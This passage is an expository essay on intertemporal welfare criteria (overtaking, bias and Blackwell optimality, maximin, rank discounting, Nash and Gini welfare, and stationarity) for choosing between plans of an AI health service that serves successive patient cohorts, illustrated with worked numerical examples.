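A fixed end date also discourages investment as the date approaches. Suppose welfare is 5 points a month, and the agent could still spend a year learning, with welfare at 2, and then provide 7. The year of learning loses 36 points and each later month gains 2, so learning raises total welfare only if more than 30 months remain. If the operators renew the service two years at a time and count only the months already agreed, the agent will never start learning, even if the renewals go on for decades.

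### Comparing plans without an end date

For systems with no planned end, economists and operations researchers compare running totals. Let D_T be the lead of stream u over stream v after T months:

D_T = (u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) + … + (u_T − v_T)

The *overtaking* criterion ranks u at least as high as v if

lim inf D_T ≥ 0 as T → ∞.

The total for u may be behind at first, but the shortfall must eventually disappear or shrink towards zero. This rule ranks the three plans in the order B, A, C, as Basu and Mitra's did.

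The criterion fails when the lead keeps changing sign. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, gives an example in which an agent's first action leads to one of two streams:

u = (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and v = (c, 2, 0, 2, …)

The second stream is the first one delayed by a month, with c for the cohort served in the meantime. u leads by 2 − c after every odd month and by −c after every even month, so if c is between 0 and 2, neither stream overtakes the other. The long-run average does rank them, but it ranks them as tied however large c is, because both streams average 1.

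*Average overtaking*, which Veinott introduced in 1966, takes the average of the leads. It ranks u at least as high as v if

lim inf (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T)/T ≥ 0 as T → ∞.

In Jonsson's example the average lead is 1 − c, so u is better exactly when c is below 1. The criterion can also compare two services that overtaking could not rank, one that gives a constant 6 and one that gives 5 in the first month and then alternates between 8 and 4. The alternating service's leads of −1 and 1 average zero, so the two services tie. If the alternating service gave 5.5 in the first month, it would be better.

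If the operators are equally likely to retire the system in any of the first T months, the average (D₁ + … + D_T)/T is the expected lead of u on the retirement date. In average overtaking, T grows without limit.

Another approach is to assume a constant monthly chance of closure and let it shrink to zero, which amounts to letting the discount factor rise to 1. *0-discount optimality* ranks u at least as high as v if

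lim inf [γ(u₁ − v₁) + γ²(u₂ − v₂) + γ³(u₃ − v₃) + …] ≥ 0 as γ → 1.

For Jonsson's streams, the sum in brackets is 2γ/(1 + γ) − cγ, which approaches 1 − c as γ approaches 1, the same value as before. In ethics this comparison is called limit-discounted utilitarianism. Because γ approaches 1, a gain at any date, however late, eventually counts almost in full. *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum essay on an earlier version of Jonsson's result, drew the objection that discounting makes everything after some date negligible, but that is true only when γ is fixed.

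*Bias optimality* leads to the same choices by a different calculation. A policy's gain g is its long-run average, and its bias is the total amount by which welfare departs from that average:

b = lim [(u₁ − g) + (u₂ − g) + … + (u_T − g)] as T → ∞

(If the sum keeps oscillating, the bias is the average of its values.) A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest possible gain and, among policies with that gain, the highest bias from every starting state. Plan B has a gain of 7 and a bias of 12 × (2 − 7) = −60. With 5 in the first year instead of 2, the bias would be −24, and with 0 it would be −84. The version that treats the first year's patients best therefore ranks highest under bias optimality, whereas all three rank equally on the long-run average. According to *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026), bias optimality, 0-discount optimality and average overtaking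 are equivalent criteria. Jonsson specifies that the last two are equivalent when there are finitely many states and actions.

*Blackwell optimality* is slightly stricter. A policy π is Blackwell-optimal if there is some γ* below 1 such that, from every starting state,

V_γ(π) ≥ V_γ(π′) for every policy π′ and every γ from γ* up to 1,

where V_γ is the discounted sum. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. As Grand-Clément and Petrik explain, the difference between the discounted values of two stationary policies is a ratio of polynomials in γ. Unless the values are always equal, they can be equal at only finitely many discount factors. Since there are also finitely many policies to compare, there is a last point at which any two of them change places. Among the three plans, that point is at about 0.983, and above it the order is always B, A, C.

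The extra strictness makes Blackwell optimality less impartial. Suppose two plans give every cohort 7 except one, which gets 4. That cohort arrives in month 3 under the first plan and in month 5 under the second. Finite anonymity requires a tie, and bias optimality gives one. But the second plan scores higher under every discount factor below 1 because the harm comes later, so Blackwell optimality selects it. A designer who wants to treat all dates alike should use bias optimality instead.

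### Jonsson's theorem

Average overtaking could still be an arbitrary choice among rules that have not yet failed. Jonsson shows that it is not, starting from five axioms:

- Strong Pareto.
- Finite anonymity.
- If u is better than v whenever both are cut off after month n and filled up with zeros, for every large enough n, then u is at least as good as v.
- Placing the same welfare level in front of both streams, and moving everyone else back a month, does not change their ranking. (Economists call this axiom stationarity, but it does not refer to stationary policies.)
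- Adding the same stream to both u and v does not change their ranking.

The theorem applies to stationary policies in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. If a ranking satisfies the five axioms, any policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under average overtaking.

To see why, take Jonsson's two streams and suppose a compensation of c = 0.5 is enough to make the one-month delay acceptable, so that (0.5, 2, 0, 2, …) is at least as good as (2, 0, 2, 0, …). By the fourth axiom, a second delay on the same terms is also acceptable, so (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0, 2, …) is at least as good as the original. But from month 2 on, its running total is always exactly one point below the original's. For streams that end in zeros, strong Pareto, finite anonymity and the fifth axiom together imply ranking by totals. The third axiom extends this to the full streams, so the original must be better,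 which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any c below 1, and a mirror-image argument rules out refusing the delay when c is above 1.

Every comparison between stationary policies with equal gains reduces to a delay of this kind. Subtracting a copy of the stream of leads D₁, D₂, D₃, …, delayed by a month with 0 in the first month, from the original stream gives u − v. By the fifth axiom, u is at least as good as v exactly when the stream of leads is at least as good as its delayed copy. The axioms allow turning down this delay only if the leads average at least 0, which is the condition for average overtaking.

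The theorem does not guarantee that a given ranking has an optimal policy. Overtaking satisfies all five axioms but has no optimal policy in Jonsson's example. Jonsson adds two conditions that make a ranking agree completely with average overtaking. First, the ranking must compare all streams that stationary policies produce. Second, if stream u is at least as good as stream v whenever one cohort in u gets a bonus, however small, then u must be at least as good as v without the bonus. This second condition is much milder than the continuity condition that made the versions of Plan B tie, which allowed a small bonus for every cohort at once.

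Alternatively, three axioms are enough for complete agreement: strong Pareto, the fifth axiom, and a compensation principle under which delaying a stream for one month is neutral if the cohort served during that month gets the stream's long-run average.

### Why the ranking has no gaps

A complete ranking is possible here because every welfare stream that a stationary policy produces in a finite MDP is the sum of a part that repeats forever and a part whose total is finite. Plan B, for example, is a constant 7 plus a stream that is −5 for twelve months and 0 afterwards. With random transitions, expected welfare approaches a repeating cycle exponentially fast, so the departures from the cycle still have a finite total.

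If two such streams have different long-run averages, the one with the higher average is better. If the averages are equal, the differences between the repeating parts cancel over a common cycle, and the differences between the other parts add up to a total that converges. One stream's cumulative lead over the other therefore approaches a repeating pattern, which always has an average. Overtaking may fail to rank the two streams, but average overtaking always ranks them.

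The streams that the impossibility proofs rely on never arise. A stationary policy with finitely many states cannot produce blocks of good and bad months that keep getting longer, because the agent would need ever more memory to count the months in each block. A finite MDP also has only finitely many starting states and deterministic stationary policies, so designers could list all the resulting streams in order and number them. Basu and Mitra's proof, by contrast, requires a separate stream for every real number between 0 and 1.

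### Finding the policy

One way to compute such a policy is to maximise the gain first and then the bias. In *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give an algorithm that gradually adjusts a policy until its gain stops rising and then improves its bias, with a penalty that keeps the gain from falling. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* outlines a method that solves for the gain and then solves a second average-reward problem. The second problem uses the negative of the estimated bias as its reward and allows only actions that are close to gain-optimal.

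Another way is to use ordinary discounting with γ close enough to 1. In a two-state example from Dewanto and Gallagher, every policy has the same gain, and discounting finds the bias-optimal one only if γ is above 10/11. They warn against setting γ too close to 1, because the normalised value then approaches the gain and the difference between policies with the same gain becomes too small for a computer to detect. The versions of Plan B that start at 5 and at 2 differ by about 0.34 in normalised value when γ is 0.99, but by less than 0.00000004 when γ is a billionth below 1.

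It is also hard to tell whether γ is past the last point where the best policy switches. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a choice between three actions worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first is best when γ is below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2, except that the third ties with it at exactly 3/4. They prove that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times, even when there are only two policies. So an engineer who sees no change in the best policy between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 cannot conclude that it won't change at a higher γ.

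Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, calculate how close to 1 is always enough. Suppose an MDP has n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. Any optimal policy for a discount factor γ is then Blackwell-optimal if (1 − γ)/γ is smaller than

1 / (4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · K),

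where K is the largest number of ways to choose a subset of a given size from n + 1 items. With ten states, rewards up to 10 and probabilities in whole percentages, γ has to be within about 5 × 10⁻²³ of 1. This is not just excessive caution, since they construct an MDP of the same size that requires a γ within about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent any number below 1 that is closer to it than about 10⁻¹⁶.

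The requirement is much weaker if actions have deterministic results and bias optimality is enough. The three plans fit into an MDP of that kind with 38 states and rewards up to 8, for which the bound gives a γ of about 0.9999996. With that discount factor, a cohort's weight takes about 150,000 years to halve. But Plan B ranks first even at a γ of 0.983, so a designer who knows the plans can use a far lower factor than the general bound suggests.

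*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell optimality to language models that reason before answering. With γ = 1, training maximises the success rate regardless of how long the reasoning is. A low γ can favour a quick method that fails more often. Blackwell optimality selects the shortest reasoning among the methods with the highest success rate.

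### When a small long-run gain outweighs everything else

Bias protects early cohorts only when the gains are exactly equal. Suppose a harsher version of Plan B gives its first twelve cohorts 0 instead of 2 and everyone afterwards 7.01 instead of 7. Its gain is higher, so it ranks above the original under overtaking, average overtaking, bias optimality and Blackwell optimality. The first year's cohorts lose 24 points in total, which take 200 years to make up. No one expects a prescription service to last that long, so in this case the plain total over a realistic lifetime is the better guide.

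Exact ties are also impossible to verify from data. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, consider an agent choosing between a policy that earns 2 per step in the long run and one that earns 2 + θ but has a worse start. The better start decides the choice only if θ is exactly zero, which no statistical test can establish.

The algorithm treats policies as tied if their estimated values are close, and reduces the tolerance as data comes in. After 10,000 steps, the tolerance is 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. With this rule, the probability of recommending a wrong policy shrinks to zero as the data grows. But the algorithm can certify its answer in finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the standard optimality equations for gain and bias. This restriction applies whether the goal is the best gain, the best bias or Blackwell optimality. The result also depends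 on the agent always being able to get back to any state, so that no mistake is permanent. While it learns, the algorithm picks its actions at random, which would be hard to defend if each action were a medical treatment.

Designers who do not know the transition probabilities can plan for the worst case within a plausible range. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) shows that a Blackwell-optimal policy may then not exist, because the worst-case values of two policies can keep crossing as γ approaches 1. For any chosen margin, some policy still stays within that margin of the best for all γ close enough to 1. A Blackwell-optimal policy does exist for most ranges used in practice, provided the uncertainty about each action in each state is independent of the rest. If the uncertainty is linked across actions, even a policy with the best worst-case average may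 not exist.

### Agents that keep changing

Jonsson's theorem fails if there are infinitely many states, because a policy can then be 0-discount optimal without being optimal under average overtaking. *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* suggests that finitely many states may be enough, since a brain has finitely many neurons. A computer's memory is also finite. But a system that records what it has learned about millions of patients has far more possible states than the number of months it will run. In theory, its stream must eventually settle into a cycle, but the service may close long before then.

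Learning causes a related problem, because an agent that revises its policy does not follow a stationary one unless the state includes everything it has learned, which makes the number of states enormous or infinite. Jonsson could not determine whether the theorem holds for changing policies in a finite MDP. A positive result does cover changing policies, even with infinitely many states. It shows that a policy that is optimal under average overtaking is optimal under every ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, the fifth axiom and a generalised compensation principle, although a policy that is optimal under average overtaking may not exist.

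The essay also points out that the rewards in an MDP are fixed, whereas people may change their minds about what matters, for example after discovering that insects are more conscious than they thought. Similarly, a health service could find that a side effect is worse than its welfare scores reflected, and the policy that was optimal under the old scores might not be optimal under the new ones.

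### Indifference to how welfare is spread

None of these criteria depends on how a given total is divided among cohorts. Suppose Plan B's first year gave six cohorts 0 and six cohorts 4, instead of 2 to all twelve. The sum is 24 either way, so the two versions tie under both average overtaking and bias optimality. The criteria also use expected welfare, so they rank an even chance of 1 or 4 for a cohort above a guaranteed 2.

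The indifference comes from the fifth axiom. To show that the theorem needs this axiom, Jonsson gives a rule that violates it but satisfies the other four. The rule adds up the cubes of welfare levels, which favours inequality. It ranks (3, 0), which scores 27, above (2, 2), which scores 16. If the second cohort gets one more point in both cases, the order reverses, because (3, 1) scores 28 and (2, 3) scores 35.

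Adding up square roots instead would favour equality. The even version of Plan B's first year would score about 17, and the uneven version 12. This rule also violates the fifth axiom, but someone who cares most about the worst-off cohort has a good reason to accept that. An extra point for a cohort at 0 makes its situation less urgent, so that point can reasonably change which of two plans is better.

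## Which rules protect the worst-off cohort?

The simplest rule that gives priority to the worst-off is *maximin*, which scores a stream by its lowest level of welfare:

W(u) = min(u₁, u₂, u₃, …)

(If the levels keep falling towards some number without reaching it, that number is the score.) Plan A scores 6, Plan C scores 5 and Plan B scores 2. Maximin treats all dates alike and gives an agent a number to maximise, so by Basu and Mitra's theorem it can't satisfy strong Pareto. For example, if everyone after Plan B's first year were raised from 7 to 10, the plan would still score 2.

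*Leximin* compares the worst-off cohorts first, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. It also ranks the plans in the order A, C, B. With finitely many cohorts it satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, although no single score can reproduce its ranking on a continuous scale. With infinitely many cohorts, an explicit leximin rule must either leave some pairs of streams unranked or ignore some cohorts. *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams* (Asheim and Zuber, 2013) ignores any cohort that has infinitely many others below it. This rule ignores Plan C's first 24 cohorts, so Plan C ties with a plan that gives everyone 5.

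Maximin and leximin both forbid an early sacrifice, however small, no matter how much later cohorts would gain. Both rank 6 for every cohort above 5.9 for the first cohort and 10 for all the others. Adding up welfare instead allows any early loss, however large, because even a tiny monthly gain outweighs it if the service lasts long enough.

### Rawls's own answer

Rawls did not apply maximin between generations, although economists often call the rule Rawlsian. His difference principle allows inequalities within a society only if they benefit the worst-off. *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls' Just Savings Principle* (Figuieres, Long and Tidball, 2016) explains that he saw an obstacle to extending this principle over time, because later generations cannot help poor earlier ones. If the first generation is the poorest, any saving makes it poorer, so maximin would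 forbid saving and keep its successors poor too.

Rawls proposed a *just savings principle*. Each generation passes on more than it received until society can support just institutions and basic liberties. After that, no further net saving is necessary. Rawls did not say how much each generation should save. He hoped only to exclude extremes, such as the very high saving that undiscounted utilitarianism can demand of the first generations.

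In an AI service, the first phase would correspond to the learning required to meet people's basic needs. If a welfare of 6 already meets those needs, the principle gives no reason to put twelve cohorts at 2 so that later ones can have 7. It might give one if everyone would otherwise stay at 3. The obstacle Rawls identified is also smaller here, because an operator can borrow against future revenue and compensate the first patients immediately, at least for losses that money can make up.

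Figuieres and colleagues study a formula that mixes maximin with a discounted sum. In normalised form it is

W(u) = θ · min(u₁, u₂, …) + (1 − θ)(1 − γ)(u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …),

where θ is a weight between 0 and 1. The second part ensures strong Pareto, but it also gives up finite anonymity. They prove that the gap between the richest and poorest generations is smaller under this rule than under discounting alone.

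With γ = 0.99, Plan B ranks first if θ is below about 0.097, and Plan A ranks first above that. A small weight on the worst-off is therefore enough to rule out the learning year. The formula's weakness is that its first part depends only on the lowest level, not on how many people are at that level. At θ = 0.2, Plan A would still rank above a version of Plan B in which only one cohort got 2.

### Discounting only a better future

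Ordinary discounting with a low γ favours early cohorts even when they are the best off, which is why it selects Plan C. *Sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, which Asheim and Mitra (2008) present in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth*, removes that effect. Let V be the value of the stream from the second cohort onward. The value of the whole stream is then

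- (1 − γ)u₁ + γV, if u₁ is no higher than V;
- V, if u₁ is higher than V.

The present cohort therefore counts only if it is no better off than the future. Plan C is worth 5 from month 25 on. The cohort in month 24 has 8, which is more than 5, so it does not count, and neither does any earlier cohort. Plan C's value is 5 whatever γ is. In Plan B, each early cohort is worse off than those that follow, so ordinary discounting applies and the value is 2 + 5γ¹².

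The ethical condition behind this rule is Hammond Equity for the Future, which Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2012) explain in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*. If the present generation makes a sacrifice that gives every later generation the same gain, and is still better off than they are afterward, the resulting stream must be at least as good as the original. For example, (7, 6, 6, …) must be at least as good as (8, 5, 5, …).

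The condition also applies if the later cohorts rise only from 5 to 5.001. In a service that closes after five years, their gains would total less than 0.06 points, against a loss of 1 for the first cohort. The condition makes sense if the gains go on forever, but it is hard to justify for a system that will soon close.

*Rank-discounted utilitarianism* assigns weights by position in the welfare distribution instead of by date. Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, sort the cohorts from worst-off to best-off, with levels u₍₁₎, u₍₂₎, u₍₃₎ and so on, and calculate

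W(u) = (1 − β)(u₍₁₎ + βu₍₂₎ + β²u₍₃₎ + …),

where β is a factor between 0 and 1 that applies to ranks. Some streams can't be sorted in this way. In Plan C, the cohorts at 8 would have to come after infinitely many cohorts at 5. Zuber and Asheim give no weight to cohorts with infinitely many others below them, so Plan C is again worth 5. Plan B is worth 2 + 5β¹².

Under both rules, Plan C loses to Plan A at every discount factor, and Plan B ranks above Plan A only if the twelfth power of the factor exceeds 0.8. A lower factor favours the plan whose worst-off cohort fares best, whereas under ordinary discounting it favoured Plan C. Early sacrifice is still possible, since with a factor of 0.99, Plan B would beat Plan A even if the bad period lasted 22 months. Asheim and Zuber prove that rank discounting approaches their version of leximin as the discount factor β approaches 0.

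Zuber and Asheim show that, under rank discounting, a stronger aversion to inequality raises the discount rate if later people are better off than the present generation and lowers it if they are worse off.

Sustainable discounting and rank discounting differ in how they treat dates. Suppose one cohort gets 2, another gets 4, and everyone after them gets 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, sustainable discounting gives 6.23 if the cohort that gets 2 comes first and 6.25 if it comes second. The worse hardship counts slightly less when it comes later, so the rule violates finite anonymity. Rank discounting gives 6.23 in both cases.

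But rank discounting gives up stationarity, the condition that putting the same level in front of two streams does not change their order. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020) prove in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* that no score can satisfy both stationarity and finite anonymity if it meets three modest conditions. It must never fall when welfare rises, it must fall when only the first cohort of a constant stream becomes worse off, and it must not jump everywhere as the level of a constant stream changes. Giving up stationarity can make an agent abandon its own plans.

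The main objection to both rules is that they ignore too many people. Suppose one service gives 0 to one cohort in every hundred and 10 to the rest, while another gives 10 to one cohort in every hundred and 0 to the rest. If both continue forever, maximin, sustainable discounting and rank discounting all give them a score of 0. Most people would prefer the first service, including most people who care about the worst-off.

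Zuber and Asheim acknowledge a starker case. Suppose the levels in one stream are 3.3, 6.7, 2.5, 7.5, 2, 8 and so on, with the odd terms falling towards 0 and the even terms rising towards 10. Rearranging the same levels as 2.5, 3.3, 2, 6.7, 1.7, 7.5 and so on makes every cohort worse off. Rank discounting still treats the two streams as equally good, because it does so for all rearrangements, even those that move infinitely many cohorts.

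Some insensitivity is unavoidable if an agent needs a score. The *Pigou–Dalton principle* requires that a stream gets better when welfare moves from a better-off cohort to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion* (Alcantud, 2011) considers the weaker requirement that this holds when the worse-off cohort gains more than the other loses. No score for all infinite streams can satisfy even that and also never fall when welfare rises. The proof needs only the welfare levels 0, 4, 6 and 7 and, like Basu and Mitra's, gives every real number its own interval. Rank discounting satisfies a milder condition, that such transfers never make a stream worse, provided the scale does not favour high levels too strongly.

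### Chichilnisky's rule

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky is concerned instead that a rule might let either early or distant generations decide everything. Under a *dictatorship of the present*, whenever one stream ranks above another, there is a date after which no change in welfare could reverse the ranking. Ordinary discounting has this property. With γ = 0.99, Plan B ranks above Plan A, and would still do so if, after about 27 years, Plan B's cohorts fell to 0 and Plan A's rose to 10. Under a *dictatorship of the future*, the welfare of any finite number of cohorts has no effect on the ranking. The long-run average has this property.

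Asheim and colleagues prove that a score satisfying strong Pareto, stationarity and continuity must be a dictatorship of the present, at least among streams that settle at some level. Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, avoids both dictatorships by adding a term for the distant future to a discounted sum. For streams that settle, a normalised version is

W(u) = (1 − θ)(1 − γ)(u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …) + θ · lim uₜ,

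where θ is now the weight on the limit. The rule keeps strong Pareto and continuity but gives up stationarity and finite anonymity.

Suppose γ¹² = 0.5, so that a year's delay halves a cohort's weight in the discounted sum. The values are then

- Plan A: 6
- Plan B: 4.5 + 2.5θ
- Plan C: 7.25 − 2.25θ

Plan C ranks first if θ is below about 0.56, Plan A between about 0.56 and 0.6, and Plan B above 0.6. Plan A never ranked first under ordinary discounting, but it can here because it is a compromise between a plan that is best early and one that is best late. It does so only for a narrow range of θ, and the axioms do not determine θ.

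The rule gives little weight to people between the early years and the distant future. Suppose θ is 0.5 and a service that normally gives everyone 6 gives its users 0 in years 11 through 20. Those cohorts come too late to matter much in the discounted sum and have no effect on the limit, so the whole decade at 0 lowers the score by only about 0.003. Under maximin, the score would fall from 6 to 0.

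There may also be no best plan. Suppose welfare is 6 until the operators run a learning year, during which it is 2, and is 7 forever after. With the same γ and θ, starting the learning year after n months gives a value of 6.5 − 0.75γⁿ. Each extra month of delay raises the value, but postponing forever lowers it to 6. Asheim and colleagues find the same problem in Ramsey's model of saving, where it is always better to delay concern for the infinite future a little longer, but not to delay it forever.

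A service with an end date has no infinite future to weight. Chichilnisky describes the finite version as giving declining weights to successive generations, plus some extra weight to the last. That may be reasonable for a society whose last generation stands for everyone who follows. For a prescription service, it would give extra weight to the patients using it in the month it closes, unless the last term stood for what the service leaves behind.

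### Nash welfare and other means

For a service with a finite life, it is possible to give priority to the worse-off without ignoring anyone. *Nash welfare*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the geometric mean:

W(u) = (u₁ × u₂ × … × u_T)^(1/T)

Under this rule, equal percentage gains have equal value, so raising one cohort from 2 to 4 matters as much as raising another from 4 to 8. The rule satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity as long as all levels are above 0. Like the sum of square roots, it violates the axiom that adding the same stream to two others never changes how they rank.

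The geometric mean belongs to the family of *p-means*:

M_p(u) = [(u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + u_Tᵖ)/T]^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. A designer can therefore give the worse-off more priority by choosing a lower p. The table shows which plan ranks first for each length of service.

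| p | Plan C first | Plan A first | Plan B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | Up to month 65 | Never | From month 67 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | Up to month 61 | Months 62–97 | From month 98 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | Up to month 53 | Months 55–179 | From month 181 |
| −5 | Up to month 36 | Months 37–5,416 | From month 5,417 |
| −∞ (minimum) | Up to month 24 | From month 25 | Never |

The missing months are ties. Under Nash welfare, Plan B has to last just over eight years to justify its first year. With p = −5, it would have to last 451 years, which effectively bans it for any real service.

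Nash welfare depends on where zero falls on the scale. If operators added a point to every level, so that welfare ran from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, Plan B would move into first place in month 89 instead of month 98. A single cohort at 0 also makes the whole score 0, so the agent would have no reason to treat anyone else well. If designers take the limit of the geometric mean over an endless life, Plan B gets 7 again and its first year no longer affects the score, so the protection depends on using a finite horizon.

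*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes the geometric mean in a class of welfare functions for agents that serve many people. The class excludes weights that favour particular people, such as important customers, because they violate impartiality, and it would exclude discount factors on cohorts for the same reason. Researchers also use the geometric mean to define Nash regret, a measure of an agent's performance while it learns.

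### Agents that maximise generalised Gini welfare

In reinforcement learning, a common choice is *generalised Gini welfare*. It sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives each position a fixed weight:

W(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + w_D u₍D₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_D > 0

Almost equal weights make this weighted sum nearly the average, and putting almost all the weight on the first position makes it nearly maximin. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) adapts three standard learning algorithms to maximise the sum, with each weight half the one before. In that paper, u₍₁₎ is the worst-off user's total or average reward over the whole run, not in a single step.

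The adapted agents produced more equal outcomes than the standard ones in all three tasks: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling traffic lights at a junction of four roads, and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers. In the conservation task, the total population density was lower under the adapted agents, but the rarer species did better.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) adds past rewards to what the agent can observe. In one example, two users have received 10 and 0 so far, and the agent can now give them 0 and 10, or 5 each. Each option's score weights the smaller amount by 0.8 and the larger by 0.2. If the agent counts only future rewards, the equal split scores 5 and the other option scores 2. If it also counts past rewards, the equal split leaves the users with 15 and 5 and scores 7, while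 the other option brings both to 10 and scores 10. In tests with up to seven objectives, agents with this memory generally had higher Gini scores than agents without it, and agents that could also choose actions at random did best.

Both sets of experiments involve a fixed group of users. If each "user" is a monthly cohort, a service that runs for ten years has 120 of them, and weights that work for two species become extreme. Halving the weight at each position is rank discounting with β = 0.5. Over ten years, this is nearly the same as maximin, and the scores are 6 for Plan A, 5.00 for Plan C and 2.00 for Plan B. With β = 0.99 and weights that add up to 1, Plan B leads with 6.19, followed by Plan A with 6 and Plan C with 5.35. With the same β over five years, Plan A scores 6, Plan C 5.99 and Plan B 5.75.

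Designers who copy the weights from an existing algorithm would therefore make an ethical choice without noticing it. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers with conflicting preferences, avoids this by using Gini welfare with halving weights only to describe its results. It aims to find the possible compromises and leaves open which is fair.

Memory also has a different role, because an agent cannot compensate a cohort that has left, but past cohorts still affect everyone's rank. Suppose the twelve cohorts of one year have already had 2, and the operators are considering a second year in which twelve more would have 2. With β = 0.99 and no end date, the new cohorts would have a total weight of about 0.101 if the past ones keep their ranks, and 0.114 if the ranking starts afresh. Remembering the first bad year gives the second slightly less weight, which would be hard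 to justify to the people about to live through it.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two cohorts gets a welfare of 8 and which gets 2. Each can expect 5, so applying the Gini formula to expected welfare gives 5. Applying it after the toss, with a weight of two thirds on the worse-off cohort and one third on the other, gives 4. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the first method, which is reasonable for users who return many times, because good and bad luck can even out. A cohort of new arrivals is served once, so a designer who cares about actual inequality should apply the formula after the toss.

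Either way, the agent needs more than a reward for each month. No fixed monthly reward can express the Gini score, because the weight of this month's cohort depends on how many other cohorts are worse off, including some that have not arrived yet. Sustainable discounting is easier to compute when the results of actions are certain, because the agent can start with an estimate for a late month and work backwards, comparing each cohort only with the value of what follows. However, it may give two cohorts with the same needs different weights because of their dates.

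## Can an agent be fair to later people and still keep to its plans?

An agent can abandon a plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose it uses rank discounting with a factor of 0.5, so the worst-off cohort has half of the total weight, the next worst-off has a quarter, and so on. It can give every cohort 4, or it can give 4 to the first cohort, 0 to the second and 10 to all the others. In month 1, the even plan scores 4 and the uneven plan scores 3.5, so the agent chooses the even plan. In month 2, it applies the same rule to the cohorts still to come. The even plan still scores 4, but the uneven plan now scores 5, so the agent switches and gives the second cohort 0.

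The switch happens because the first cohort no longer counts in month 2. In month 1, its level of 4 was the second-worst in the uneven plan, so it received a quarter of the weight, and all the cohorts at 10 together received only a quarter. In month 2, those cohorts receive half. Asheim and colleagues use the same numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, to show that rank discounting violates stationarity.

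### Stationarity, time consistency and time invariance

Economists distinguish three properties that an agent's rankings can have:

- *Stationarity*: if two plans treat the first cohort alike, removing that cohort and moving everyone else forward a month does not change today's ranking.
- *Time consistency*: if two plans treat the first cohort alike, next month's ranking of what remains of them is the same as today's ranking of the full plans.
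- *Time invariance*: the agent uses the same rule at every date, as if the service had just begun.

Any two of these properties imply the third. They concern three rankings: today's ranking of two full plans that share a first month, today's ranking of the same plans without that month, and next month's ranking of what remains. Each property requires a different pair of rankings to agree, so if two properties hold, all three rankings agree. An agent whose rule is not stationary must therefore depart from its plans or change its rule as time passes.

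The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced stationarity in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). He later warned that it implies nothing about how anyone will rank plans a period later, as *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) points out. People often have stationary preferences without being time consistent, or the reverse. In the experiments reported in *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015), at least half of the participants were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent participants had stationary preferences, so they must have changed their rule for ranking plans over time.

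To stick to its plan, a maximin agent has to keep counting past cohorts. After the first month of Plan B, it has already given one cohort 2, so it ranks all futures in which nobody falls below 2 as equally good and has no reason to give later cohorts 7 instead of 2. If it stops counting past cohorts, it will protect later ones, but it may drop its original plan.

### Why stationarity favours the present

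Asheim and colleagues show that continuity, strong Pareto and stationarity together make the present a dictator. The rough intuition is that the first cohort takes a share of the total weight, the second takes a share of what is left, and so on, until nothing remains for the distant future.

The argument is short for plans that start with a constant level. We can scale the scores so that a plan giving everyone the same level has that level as its score. If a plan gives 5 for n months and then 10 forever, each extra month at 5 lowers its score, but never below 5, so the score approaches some limit L as n grows. By stationarity, the plan's score doesn't change if we replace everything after the first month with a constant level that has the same score as the part it replaces. By continuity, one month at 5 followed by L forever must then score L. If L were above 5, that plan would have to score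 less than L by strong Pareto, so L must be 5. By the same reasoning, the score of 6 for n months followed by 0 forever approaches 6.

If n is large enough, 6 for n months and then 0 forever therefore ranks above 5 for n months and then 10 forever. With ordinary discounting and γ = 0.99 per month, n needs to be at least 239 months, or about 20 years. *Impossibility results in the axiomatic theory of intertemporal choice* concludes that no discount factor, however close to 1, can be fair under such assumptions.

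Under the same three conditions, it is better to postpone a hardship. Suppose one cohort has to get 2 and everyone else gets 7. If month 1 were at least as good a time for the hardship as month 2, then by stationarity month 2 would be at least as good as month 3, and so on, so month 1 would be at least as good as any later month. But a plan with the hardship in a very distant month scores almost 7, while a plan with it in month 1 scores clearly less. So month 2 must be better than month 1. Koopmans called this preference impatience.

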